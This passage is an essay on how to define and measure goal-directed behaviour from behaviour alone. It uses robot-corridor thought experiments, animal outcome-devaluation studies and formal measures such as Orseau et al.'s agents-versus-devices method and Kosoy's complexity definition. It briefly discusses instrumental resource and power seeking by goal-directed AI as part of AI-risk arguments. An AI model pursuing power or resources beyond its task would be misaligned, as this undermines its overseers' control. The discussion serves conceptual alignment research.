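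That is a good reply to someone who wants to derive conclusions about AI from mathematics. The behavioural account could accept an empirical premise, but not one that makes whether a system has a goal depend on what other people care about. Suppose a composer becomes obsessed with one sequence of fifteen twitches and pays to have robots perform it. Someone now cares about that sequence, so by Wei Dai's rule it becomes a separate outcome. An unrelated robot that has always twitched in that sequence would suddenly have a candidate for a goal, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

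The rule also requires us to already know which things are optimisation processes, which is close to what we wanted to find out. And it doesn't exclude the dissimilar-action picker. An engineer testing a robot's motors might well want it to keep changing its movements, so an optimisation process could optimise for the number of changes.

### The shortest explanation

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepted that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but thought it more useful to ask whether modelling a system that way is a good idea. For Fernandez, a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. That method may be best because it saves effort, as it does for people playing against Dennett's chess computer.

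Fernandez also had a less personal standard, the length of the shortest computer program that predicts the behaviour. One program for the twitching robot prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another contains a model of the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that maximises a utility function satisfied only by what the robot actually does. The second program is longer and its predictions are no better. If the pattern of twitches is complicated, both programs have to include it, but the second also has to include the world model and the procedure for choosing a twitch.

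The same comparison can favour a goal if we look at enough situations. Suppose a novelty-seeker makes 15 left-or-right choices in one building. A list of those choices takes 15 bits, which is much shorter than any program that plans a route. But if it makes 15 choices in each of a thousand buildings, the list takes 15,000 bits, while a program that reads each floor plan and looks for unseen rooms stays the same length however many buildings we add. By this standard, one short run is very weak evidence of a goal. The result also depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That amount can easily change the result when the record is 15 bits long, but it matters less as the record grows. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness that use simplicity in related ways.

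Shah objected that Fernandez's definition covers too much to support an argument about the dangers of AI. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and this may be the best model available to someone without technical knowledge, but they still shouldn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. One reply was that a definition can count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous, because the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a laptop should count as having a goal just because its owner knows little about computers. The program-length standard avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the owner knows.

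Another commenter thought the definition would be hard to use. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out what it would do and compare that with what various maximisers would do. But once we had worked out the AI's behaviour, we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when a program "models a system as a maximiser". If the shortest program that predicts a robot contains a search over routes, we might say that it models the robot as seeking something, or merely that it contains a search. Mechanistic accounts raise the same question about the robot itself rather than the program that predicts it. The standard is still behavioural in one important respect, since two robots with the same policy have the same shortest program.

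We still need the comparison with other explanations even if we accept only utility functions with short descriptions. Shah thought that simple utility functions were particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour, but "differ from your last action" is as short as "see new things". It may be shorter when written out in full, because the picker needs to remember only one action, while the novelty-seeker has to keep track of rooms and recognise when two are the same.

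Fernandez's comparison does better here. If there are only two actions, the rule "do the other one" predicts the picker, and a program that describes the picker as maximising the number of changes would be longer for no benefit. But a short rule also predicts the robot that chalks the doorways it goes through and prefers unmarked ones. Fernandez's standard would therefore group the robot with the picker, although only the robot reliably finds new rooms. The standard separates behaviour that a short rule can predict from behaviour that calls for a planner, and an agent can reliably bring something about without planning.

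### Labels, movements and effects

Shah describes an agent that chooses actions whose names begin with A. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* noticed that this agent judges actions by how someone has represented them, and proposed a different kind of restriction, that goals must not depend on representation. This rule would also exclude a program that searches through policies and stops as soon as a certain number appears in one of its registers, whichever policy it is considering at the time.

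We can test for this by changing the names. Suppose a robot's controls are labelled "advance" and "retreat", and someone relabels them "go forward" and "abandon position". Each control does what it did before, but the A agent switches from "advance" to "abandon position", so it now goes backward instead of forward. A novelty-seeker that understands the new labels will carry on as before.

The commenter asked whether an agent could search for the best action and still not be goal-directed, for reasons unrelated to representation. The dissimilar-action picker seems to be one. It can compare the physical movements of climbing a staircase and going through a door without using names, so relabelling its controls would make no difference. To exclude it, we need the stronger requirement that a goal concern what the agent's actions bring about.

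Part of this demand can be stated exactly. A history is a sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, and so on, where each a is an action and each o is its result. A utility function concerns results if it gives the same number to any two histories with the same results, whatever the actions were. A function that counts the different rooms a robot enters meets this condition, because if a door and a staircase lead to the same room, the score doesn't depend on which one the robot used. A function that counts how often the robot changes its action fails, because replacing the staircase with the door can change the score even though the robot visits the same rooms.

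Scoring only the results of actions isn't enough by itself, because twitches have results too. They at least move the air. If every sequence of twitches moves the air differently, we can assign utility 1 to the air movements that occurred and 0 to all others, which makes the twitching robot a perfect maximiser again. To rule out more behaviour, we have to vary what the actions do and require one utility function to fit the robot's behaviour in every case.

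Suppose a robot visits 15 buildings and in each one chooses between a left door and a right door. One door leads to a room it has seen and the other to a room it hasn't, and the robot knows which is which. There are again 32,768 ways to make the choices. But now suppose a utility function can depend only on whether the chosen room is new, and must do so in the same way in every building.

| What the utility function prefers | Ways of choosing that maximise it |
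|---|---|
| New rooms | 1 |
| Familiar rooms | 1 |
| Neither | 32,768 |

If we set aside indifference, 32,766 of the 32,768 ways of choosing fit no permitted goal. A robot that always goes left is one of them, unless the new rooms are all on the same side. We could allow a few mistakes and say that a robot seeks new rooms if it chooses them at least 13 times out of 15. Only 121 ways of choosing, or about 0.4% of the total, pass that test, so a robot that chose at random would rarely pass.

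The behavioural account can rule out many behaviours, but only after someone has decided which differences between results matter. If the utility function can also depend on which building the robot is in, it can rank new rooms higher in some buildings and familiar rooms higher in the rest. Each of the 32,768 ways of choosing then fits its own goal again. Wei Dai tried to settle which differences matter by asking which ones matter to optimisation processes, and Fernandez's standard would penalise a function that needs a long list of buildings. Either approach could help, but neither is enough alone.

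The line between an action and its result also varies between agents. A dancer's goal may be a movement of her own body, even if nothing else in the room changes. If her knee is stiff, she uses her muscles differently to make the same movement, so for her the movement is a result. If a robot merely sends its motors a different command each time and carries on when they jam, its action is the command, and the movement doesn't affect what it does next. We have to say where the agent ends before we can say whether its goal concerns something it brings about.

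### Pressure towards coherence

Even if every behaviour fits some utility function, some behaviours may be much more common than others. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah's argument dealt only with what coherence logically implies. Coherence might rule out no behaviour and still make some more likely.

Grace also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. She imagined a twitching creature called Alex. An observer can always say that Alex wants exactly those twitches, but the twitching may come from a conflict among other preferences Alex has. If Alex can notice the conflict and change, it probably will, and then it will behave differently, even though the observer's utility function fit its earlier behaviour.

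Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may have wanted that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses. So do its makers, and a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

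Grace expected such changes to make agents more goal-directed in Shah's sense. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to want some intricate sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so have more effect on the world. She didn't claim that the pressure to change was strong. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature with nothing like preferences may feel no such pressure from within. AI Impacts' later summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, still counts any history of behaviour as consistent with coherence.

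In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she hadn't explained what the inner preferences were. The closest she came to a definition was a footnote about a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Because this definition is behavioural, he thought the triviality problem would return. Shah and Grace disagreed less than it had first seemed. They agreed that an agent with some drive towards something might come under pressure to pursue it more consistently. Shah had argued that intelligence alone doesn't show that an agent has such a drive.

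Others doubt how far the pressure goes. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than an available alternative. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that humans and other animals don't pursue one fixed utility function, and suggests that their values are influences that vary with context. A commenter there added that agents can resolve their conflicts without becoming maximisers in everything they do, since they may not want to change themselves that much.

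Grace's argument doesn't settle which utility functions count as goals, but it gives an observer some reason to expect ordinary goals more often than bizarre ones. It also fits the behavioural account better than her emphasis on inner preferences might suggest. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. The two couples therefore behave differently if we judge their behaviour over a long enough period and in enough situations.

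A robot with one drive towards unseen rooms and another towards its charger might spend the afternoon going back and forth in a corridor. If it can detect that it is wasting power, it may start to charge fully before exploring, which will let it see more rooms. If it can't, and nobody intervenes, Grace's argument gives us no reason to expect it to leave the corridor.

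## What separates seeking novel experience from picking dissimilar actions?

The novelty-seeker and the dissimilar-action picker are easier to compare in a straight corridor than in a building. The corridor has 11 cells, numbered 1 to 11 from left to right. A robot starts in the middle, in cell 6, and has 15 steps. At each step it presses a "left" or "right" button and moves one cell in that direction, or stays where it is if a wall is in the way. It sees a cell only by standing in it, and the starting cell counts as seen.

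With two buttons, the action least like the last one is always the other button, so the picker alternates. If it begins with "right", it moves back and forth between cells 6 and 7. After 15 steps, it has switched buttons 14 times, the most possible, and has seen 2 cells.

A novelty-seeker that plans its route (the planner) goes right five times, to cell 11, and then left ten times, to cell 1. It sees the last of the 11 cells on its 15th step, and no route is faster. It switches buttons only once, and its first five steps left show it nothing new because they take it back through cells 10 to 6. If we judged the robots by the variety of their actions, we would call the picker more adventurous.

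### Exploring without a plan

A robot can do well in this corridor without planning. Suppose another robot counts its visits to each cell and always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lower count. If the counts are equal, it tosses a coin.

The first coin toss decides which way this tally robot sets off. If it goes right, the cell ahead always has a tally of 0 and the cell behind a tally of 1, so it continues to cell 11, where it can only turn back to cell 10. There it tosses again, because it has been in cells 9 and 11 once each. If the coin sends it to cell 9, it keeps going left and reaches cell 1 on step 15; if the coin sends it back to cell 11, it reaches cell 1 on step 17.

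So half of the tally robot's runs are as fast as the planner's, and nobody watching one of them could tell which kind of robot made it. An even simpler robot would match the planner every time. In the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Shah described an agent that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. In this corridor it would walk to one end, turn round and walk to the other, without remembering any of the cells. Shah thought the maze agent was somewhat goal-directed, although he found it hard to see a model of the maze in it.

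*Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Sourbut, 2022) explains that such agents can seem to deliberate because the process that produced them has already done the slow work of finding behaviour that suits a particular setting. In a different setting, they may act quite unlike an agent that works out what to do as it goes along.

Moving the starting point is enough to separate the tally robot from the planner, though only over several runs. Suppose both start in cell 4 and have 13 steps. The planner goes left first, because it can then reach the near end in 3 steps and the far end in another 10, so it sees all 11 cells every time. The tally robot still tosses a coin, and half the time it goes right and sees only 8 cells before its steps run out. It sees all 11 in one run out of four.

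### Changing what the actions do

A harsher perturbation test is to swap the controls. Suppose someone rewires the robot in the original corridor after its fifth step, so that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. The planner, then in cell 11, presses "left" and bumps into the wall. It tries "right", moves to cell 10, and keeps pressing "right" until it reaches cell 1, on step 16 instead of step 15. This assumes that the planner can work out the swap from one failure. A slower learner would lose more steps.

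The picker is in cell 7 after five steps and is about to press "left". That now takes it to cell 8, "right" brings it back to cell 7, and it moves between those two cells until its steps run out. It sees 3 cells instead of 2, so the swap has accidentally helped the picker, while slightly harming the planner. We would therefore get the wrong answer if we only asked whose discoveries went up, because the planner changed its buttons and kept to its route, while the picker pressed the same buttons it would have pressed anyway and its route changed.

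The tally robot still works after the swap if it can learn which button leads to which cell. It loses one step, like the planner, and finishes on step 16 or 18. To separate these two more clearly, we need a situation where looking one cell ahead doesn't help.

Suppose a locked door at the left end, beyond cell 1, leads to a long unexplored wing. A lever in cell 11 opens the door after three pulls, and each pull takes one step. The robots have a floor plan that shows all this, and they now have 25 steps. The planner goes right to cell 11, pulls the lever on steps 6, 7 and 8, and goes left. It reaches cell 1 on step 18, enters the new wing on step 19, and has seen 18 cells by the end. While it pulls the lever, it stays in a familiar cell, repeats the same action, and sees nothing new. The pulls also delay its arrival at each of cells 5 to 1 by three steps, but they let it see seven cells it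 would otherwise have missed.

With a deadline of 15 steps, the same planner would leave the lever alone, because pulling it three times would mean visiting three fewer cells, and the planner wouldn't have time to reach the door. It would also leave the lever alone if the floor plan showed that the lever wasn't connected to anything.

The tally robot never pulls the lever, whatever the deadline, because it only compares neighbouring cells and pulling the lever doesn't take it to any of them. It walks up and down the corridor and never sees more than 11 cells. Its designer could add a rule to pull every lever three times, but the robot would then also pull the disconnected lever. The designer could add another rule for that case, and so on. Like the table player at noughts and crosses, the robot would need a rule for every situation to match the planner.

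Varied actions don't bring varied experience if they all have the same result. Suppose the robot's panel has 17 buttons: "left", "right" and 15 others that leave the robot where it is. Choosing the button least like the last one is not a complete rule, so assume, in the picker's favour, that it never presses the same button twice. Whatever order it chooses, it presses "left" and "right" at most once each, so it never sees more than 2 cells. A planner that can predict what each button does ignores the 15 spare ones and sees all 11 cells.

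| Situation | Cells the picker sees | Cells the tally robot sees | Cells the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor, 15 steps | 2 | 9 or 11 | 11 |
| Controls swapped after step 5, 15 steps | 3 | 8 or 10 | 10 |
| Lever and locked door, 25 steps | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Fifteen spare buttons, 15 steps | 1 or 2 | 9 or 11 | 11 |

The opposite arrangement is a slide projector on which one button shows a new slide and another repeats the last one. A novelty-seeker would keep pressing the first button.

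### What the planner does that the picker doesn't

The picker's policy is very simple, because its next action depends only on its last one. If we changed every result in its history, it would still do the same thing next. The planner's next action depends on the results, because it uses them to learn which cells it has seen and what the buttons do.

To be goal-directed, an agent's behaviour must depend on results and also change in ways that keep bringing about the same kind of outcome. A robot that presses "right" in cells with red floors and "left" in cells with blue ones responds to what it sees, but that doesn't show it has a goal. Richard Kennaway combined the two requirements in a reply to Sourbut. He would call behaviour goal-directed if an agent makes certain observations and varies its actions as necessary to give those observations certain values. This definition easily fits a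 thermostat. It can also fit the planner if the observation is something like the number of cells seen so far, because no particular floor colour or cell number stays the target for long.

The lever test adds a third criterion, which is whether an agent accepts a loss now for a later gain. The tally robot walks back through cells 10 to 6 on its way to new ones, but this doesn't meet the criterion, because it isn't making the walk in order to reach the new cells. If someone bricked up the left half of the corridor and told both robots, the tally robot would still walk back, because the cell ahead would still have the lower tally. The planner would have no reason to walk back, since it goes through familiar cells only to reach something new at the other end.

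Shah made the related suggestion in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that an agent pursuing a long-term goal will probably try to gain resources and power, because they make the goal easier to achieve. He saw this as a consequence of goal-directedness rather than part of its definition, since resources help with many different goals. Opening the door is a very modest example, because it gives the planner access to the wing ten steps before the planner can use it.

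The remaining criterion is indifference to how actions are labelled. To the robot, swapping the wiring of two buttons is the same as swapping their names. A planner that has to discover the swap loses a step, but one that knows about it in advance should lose nothing. As we saw earlier, the picker can pass this test too, so it can't distinguish the two robots by itself.

Adaptation is a matter of degree. One agent may recover from swapped controls within one step and another within fifty, and an agent may cope with locked doors but not with darkness. Willingness to give something up now for something later is also a matter of degree, since the door might need three pulls or three thousand. Dependence on results is all or nothing in one sense, because either some change in the results would alter the agent's actions or none would, but it can be strong or weak. Indifference to labels is the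 closest to a yes-or-no matter, though even people who know that someone has swapped two taps will sometimes turn the wrong one.

Shah also thought that goal-directedness was a continuous spectrum, though he knew several people who treated it more like a threshold. The corridor example supports his view. The tally robot depends on results, recovers from some disturbances and reliably finds new cells, so it would be odd to group it with the picker, but it is clearly worse than the planner at bringing about new experience. It seems best to treat accepting a short-term loss as something that makes an agent more goal-directed, not as a requirement for having a goal at all.

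### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists use a behavioural test called outcome devaluation to judge whether an animal is acting for the sake of a result. An experimenter trains the animal to do something for a reward, then makes the reward less attractive without letting the animal repeat the action. Later the animal gets another chance to act.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a standard version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. If it then presses the lever less, psychologists conclude that it was pressing to get the pellets and call the pressing goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse to eat the pellets, they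 call the pressing a habit, triggered by the surroundings. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so illness alone can't explain a difference.

The lever delivers no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now led to something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats in a test without pellets, but less than the others in a test with pellets. Anyone who had run only the second test might have thought that the rats had been working for the pellets all along.

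In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) made the reward less appealing in a gentler way, by letting the animals have too much of it. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a diluted nutritional drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. At first every press produced a drink. Once a mouse had learnt this, presses produced a drink only after unpredictable intervals, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and then 30 seconds for two days in some mice and seven in others.

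Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for, for 45 minutes. Before another, it had the same access to the other flavour. The experimenters then counted its presses over ten minutes in which pressing the lever delivered nothing. The second flavour controls for fullness, which might make a mouse press less but should affect both tests. The mouse should press less after drinking the flavour it had worked for than after drinking the other only if its pressing depends on how much it wants the flavour it had worked for.

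The briefly trained mice pressed significantly less when they had just filled up on the flavour they had worked for. The mice with longer training showed no significant difference between the tests. To allow for the fact that some mice press much more than others, Manusky and colleagues also calculated an index for each mouse:

devaluation index = presses after the earned flavour ÷ presses in both tests together

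A mouse that pressed 20 times after the earned flavour and 60 times after the other one would score 0.25, while a mouse that didn't care which it had drunk would score about 0.5. The two groups' scores differed significantly. This is better evidence than merely finding no effect in the longer-trained mice, which could have happened because there were too few of them.

Manusky and colleagues then reversed the effect of the lever, much as we swapped the robot's buttons. The drink now came by itself every 20 seconds, but a press restarted the timer, so pressing delayed the drink. Over an hour, the longer-trained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a short test the next day.

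Both groups of mice had learnt the task about equally well at first, and someone watching them during training might have described them all as trying to get a drink. The difference appeared only when the value of the drink changed or the lever worked differently. A few more days of training produced this difference, so it doesn't separate goal-directed mice from some other kind. The behavioural account can explain this, because one policy can respond to results after short training and ignore them after long training.

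Whether an action becomes a habit depends on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the length of training. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever while a tone was on. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, but rats that could earn one during only a random half of the tones still responded to devaluation after the same number of rewarded tones. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can turn habits back into goal-directed actions. Moving an animal to a new room for testing may therefore change whether its action is habitual, which is what the test is meant to measure.

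Psychologists usually conclude from this test that the animal has the reward in memory when it presses the lever. Someone who holds the behavioural account can use the test without drawing that conclusion. They look at whether the animal's actions change when the value of their usual result changes, before the animal has had any chance to learn from the new result.

### Showing the room in advance

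A new place loses value once an animal has seen it, just as food loses value once the animal has eaten enough. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) draw this comparison in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. They treat boredom as a kind of outcome devaluation, in which absorbing some information makes similar information less valuable. So a test for novelty-seeking can devalue the reward by showing it to the agent in advance.

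In the corridor, we could carry a robot through cells 1 to 5, let it look at each, put it down in cell 6 and give it five steps. The planner should go right, where the unseen cells are. On another day, we could start with a planner whose memory is blank and show it cells 7 to 11 instead, and it should go left. Comparing the two days rules out an effect of being carried, just as the second flavour ruled out an effect of being full. The picker alternates on both days, and a robot that goes left out of habit goes left on both.

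Only the first step counts, because after that the robot can see whether it is in a familiar cell and may turn round in response. Stopping the test there has the same purpose as withholding the pellets from the rat.

Novelty is in one respect easier to study than food, because a novelty-seeker uses up its reward by getting it. Even the planner's normal run, in which it leaves the right half of the corridor after seeing it, is therefore informative. But in a normal run the robot sees places by going to them, so an observer may wonder whether it is avoiding old places or old actions. If somebody shows it the cells instead, it has no earlier action of its own to avoid.

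*Sex-related Responsiveness to Changes in Tactile Stimulation in Hooded Rats* (Hughes and Kleindienst, 2004) describes a 1950s experiment in which Kivy, Earl and Walker let rats look through transparent barriers into the two arms of a T-shaped maze, both black or both white. They then took each rat out, replaced one arm with one of the opposite colour, and removed the barriers. More often than not, the rat entered the changed arm first. The rats had not been into either arm before, so they can't have been choosing a turn unlike their last one.

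The rats might still have preferred whichever arm stood out. To address this, Dember reversed the order, first showing his rats one black arm and one white arm, then having them choose between two arms of the same colour. They still went to the arm that had changed. Since the arms now looked alike, their current colour could not explain the choice, so the rats must have been responding to the change from what they had seen before.

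Experiments of this kind have given mixed results. Hughes and Kleindienst let rats explore a Y-shaped maze with rough or smooth floors, changed the floor in one arm, and put the rats back. Males entered the changed arm first on only 29% of trials, well below the 50% expected by chance. Females did so on 56%, which was not clearly different from chance. After their first choice, however, males that had explored the maze for six minutes re-entered the changed arm more often than chance, while those that had explored it for twelve did not. Hughes and Kleindienst suspect that fear kept the males out at first. Avoiding what is new is also a response to novelty, so the direction of the effect matters as well as its size. The rats could also put a paw into an arm before going in fully, and the experimenters didn't record these partial entries, so some rats may have felt the new floor before their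 recorded first choice.

Pre-exposure also helps interpret the older observation that an animal that has just entered one arm of a T-shaped maze tends to enter the other arm next. The animal may be seeking novelty, or it may prefer to make a different turn. According to *Spontaneous alternation behavior in animals*, a review of such experiments, invertebrates alternate mainly by varying their body turns, while vertebrates rely mostly on direction and smell. An alternating invertebrate therefore looks rather like the picker. Maze-learning researchers similarly distinguish learning to make a turn from learning to head for a place, and have traditionally regarded the turn as a habit. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that they can test this by devaluing the food at the end of the maze.

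The review found the search for changing stimulation the most compelling explanation of why animals alternate at all. But an animal could prefer unseen places without much of a search. *The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks* describes a simpler possibility, that every place provokes some exploration, but less as the animal gets used to it. The unvisited arm then attracts the animal more than the visited one. Such an animal is like the tally robot, except that its tallies fade with time. It would also pass the pre-exposure test if looking at a place were enough to get used to it. That test is good evidence against the picker's rule, but we would need something like the lever to find out whether an animal will put up with a dull stretch to reach something new.

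### Wandering off after shiny things

Chasing new things may seem to be the opposite of having a goal. Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, draws a similar contrast between a planner that finds a way past each obstacle and one that gives up or gets distracted by every new thing. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many sorts of obstacle. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

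Soares thinks that this sort of wanting is more or less the same thing as the ability to carry out long, difficult tasks, a claim that the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes. Plans keep running into problems that nobody can foresee. A system that changed targets after each one would seldom reach its original target, so a system that succeeds probably keeps returning to the same one.

Soares writes about steering the world into particular states, and the corridor planner isn't trying to reach any one cell. But it does correct course. When the buttons change, it presses the other one, and when a door is locked, it goes to the lever. In each case it goes on to see more new cells. If an outcome can be a feature of a whole history, the planner meets Soares's criterion. Its target is new things, so it is still pursuing that target when it goes after one.

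A more distractible robot, which always goes to the nearest new thing, behaves differently. Suppose both robots already know the whole corridor and are standing in cell 11, beside the lever. The door opens after three pulls in a row, and the count resets if a robot leaves cell 11 before then. Each pull also changes a lamp in cell 6 to a colour neither robot has seen, and a robot can see the lamp only from that cell. The distractible robot pulls once, walks five steps to look at the lamp, walks back, and starts again.

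In 40 steps it sees four new colours, on steps 6, 17, 28 and 39, and never opens the door. The planner pulls three times and sets off for the door. It sees one new colour as it passes the lamp, enters the wing on step 14, and has seen 27 new cells by step 40.

The distractible robot doesn't want the wing in Soares's sense, because a lamp is enough to keep it out. It also does badly if the outcome is the total amount of new experience over 40 steps. But it finds something new every 11 steps, and if we put a box in its way it might well go round it. If the outcome is seeing the next new thing as soon as possible, the robot wants that quite reliably. So to describe what a novelty-seeker is after, we need to say over what period it seeks novelty. We can find out by offering the robot different trades between one new thing now and several later. If it takes the nearer thing every time, it is predictable,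 and we can describe it as seeking immediate novelty without inventing a strange goal to fit what it did. (The triviality problem is that we can always invent one.) If it finishes the three pulls on some days and runs off to the lamp on others, for no discernible reason, it meets the criterion less well for either outcome. Soares allows for this, since he says that wanting isn't all or nothing.

The range of obstacles matters as well as the period of time. Soares attributes some wanting to a chess program because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. One of his readers objected that the program does nothing if someone tips over the board. Both points seem right, because the program can respond only to legal moves. Our planner may be similar. It copes with swapped buttons and locked doors, but it might do nothing to stop a person from carrying it out of the corridor,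 even though it would then see no more cells.

Soares adds that a system that reliably achieves one thing may have been pursuing another. An observer of early humans might have thought they wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible. Then humans invented contraception, which showed that they had wanted things like food, warmth and admiring friends, which had once gone together with spreading their genes. An observer could make the same mistake about a robot that seems to seek novelty. If the robot has lived only in buildings where the unseen rooms were far from its charger, it may have been heading away from the charger all along. The observer would find this out only by opening an unseen room next to the charger.

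## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

The corridor tests separate the planner from the picker, but they don't measure how strongly a given run supports the idea that a robot has a goal. Several researchers have tried to measure this. Most of them compare how well a goal predicts an agent's actions with how well an alternative does, such as a mechanical rule or chance.

We can score a theory's predictions in bits. A theory scores one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what the robot did, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. Guessing each of the 15 button presses by tossing a coin scores 15 bits, so a theory is useful only if it scores lower than that. Some researchers use nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

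### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalised the choice between explaining behaviour by a goal and explaining it mechanically. They define a device as a rule that turns the system's inputs and past actions into its next action, and an agent as a system that picks its actions to maximise a utility function, given some beliefs about its surroundings.

To use the method, an observer needs lists of possible devices and possible goals, with a starting weight for each item. The observer also needs a model of the surroundings to work out what an agent with each goal would do, and must allow for the agent's mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and averaged over all values of ε.

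The observer then works out how probable the observed actions are on average over the devices (M_d) and over the goals (M_g). If agents and devices seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A thermostat can be described by a rule, "if it's too cold, start heating", or by a goal, keeping the room near a set temperature, and the two descriptions are similar in length. For the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win", is very short. The network can play well without searching through future moves, so a system can look like an agent by this standard even if it only reacts.

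Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. The possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta one. A device could react only to its last action and what was in the cell ahead, which still allowed 4²⁴ different rules. The values below are in nats.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
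| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The circling triangle had about a one in 270 million probability of being an agent. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed still counted as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The triangle that switched balloons looked like an agent only because the observer had allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent explanation required 92.1 nats, and the observer favoured the non-agent explanation.

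For the random path, the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. This is less informative than it looks, because the formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, even if neither is a good description. Both explanations did worse than guessing at random among the four directions, which scores 138.6 nats over 100 steps (lower is better).

By the same formulas, the picker in our corridor takes 7 bits to encode as a device, one for its first press and three each for learning that "left" follows "right" and that "right" follows "left". The planner takes only 7.6 bits, because the rule "carry on until you meet a wall, then turn round" also predicts its whole run.

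If the goal is to see many cells, describing the planner's run takes 5 bits. One bit specifies the first press, since both directions are equally good, and the other four are needed because the observer doesn't know in advance how often the robot makes mistakes. Picking this goal from a list of four equally weighted goals takes another 2 bits. With the total at 7 bits, the probability that the planner is an agent is at least 61%. With seven or more goals on the list, the observer would probably favour the mechanical explanation.

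Describing the picker as an agent that seeks many cells would take about 21 bits, not counting the bits needed to specify the goal. But if the list of goals also includes seeing as few cells as possible, the picker pursues that goal perfectly, since its first step has to take it to a new cell and it never sees another. Describing it then takes 7 bits as an agent and 7 as a device, so like the thermostat it could be either.

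So one short run gives us little evidence. If the robots start from many different cells and have just enough steps to see the whole corridor, we can use the goal to predict which way the planner will go first, because it has to begin with the nearer end. We can't predict this by treating the planner as a device that reacts only to the cell ahead, so each new run adds about one bit of evidence for the goal.

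This method depends heavily on its lists, so one might prefer to include every rule that a computer could follow and weight each by the length of its program. Orseau and colleagues considered this but found a problem with it. One of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed length to the description, however long we watch. They suggested also penalising devices for computing time, which weakens the effect.

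### More complicated than its goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, asked whether an observer could tell from a policy alone that it is goal-directed and what its goals are. Her definition compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of what is needed to pursue it well.

Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that, for every policy π′,

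if E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

The first inequality picks out the policies expected, under the beliefs ζ, to do at least as well as π by the goal U. The second requires every one of these policies to be complicated, at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together, where D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point that favours simple environments.

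Suppose the goal and the beliefs take 200 bits to write down, and the shortest policy that does at least as well as π takes 1,000. Then g is 800. The policy π doesn't have to be perfect, because the definition only covers policies that do at least as well. Those policies include π itself, so its own program must also meet the second condition, and no very simple policy can have a high g.

This deals with the triviality problem without ruling out any goals. A utility function invented to fit a policy has to contain the policy, so it is about the same length as the policy, and g is near zero.

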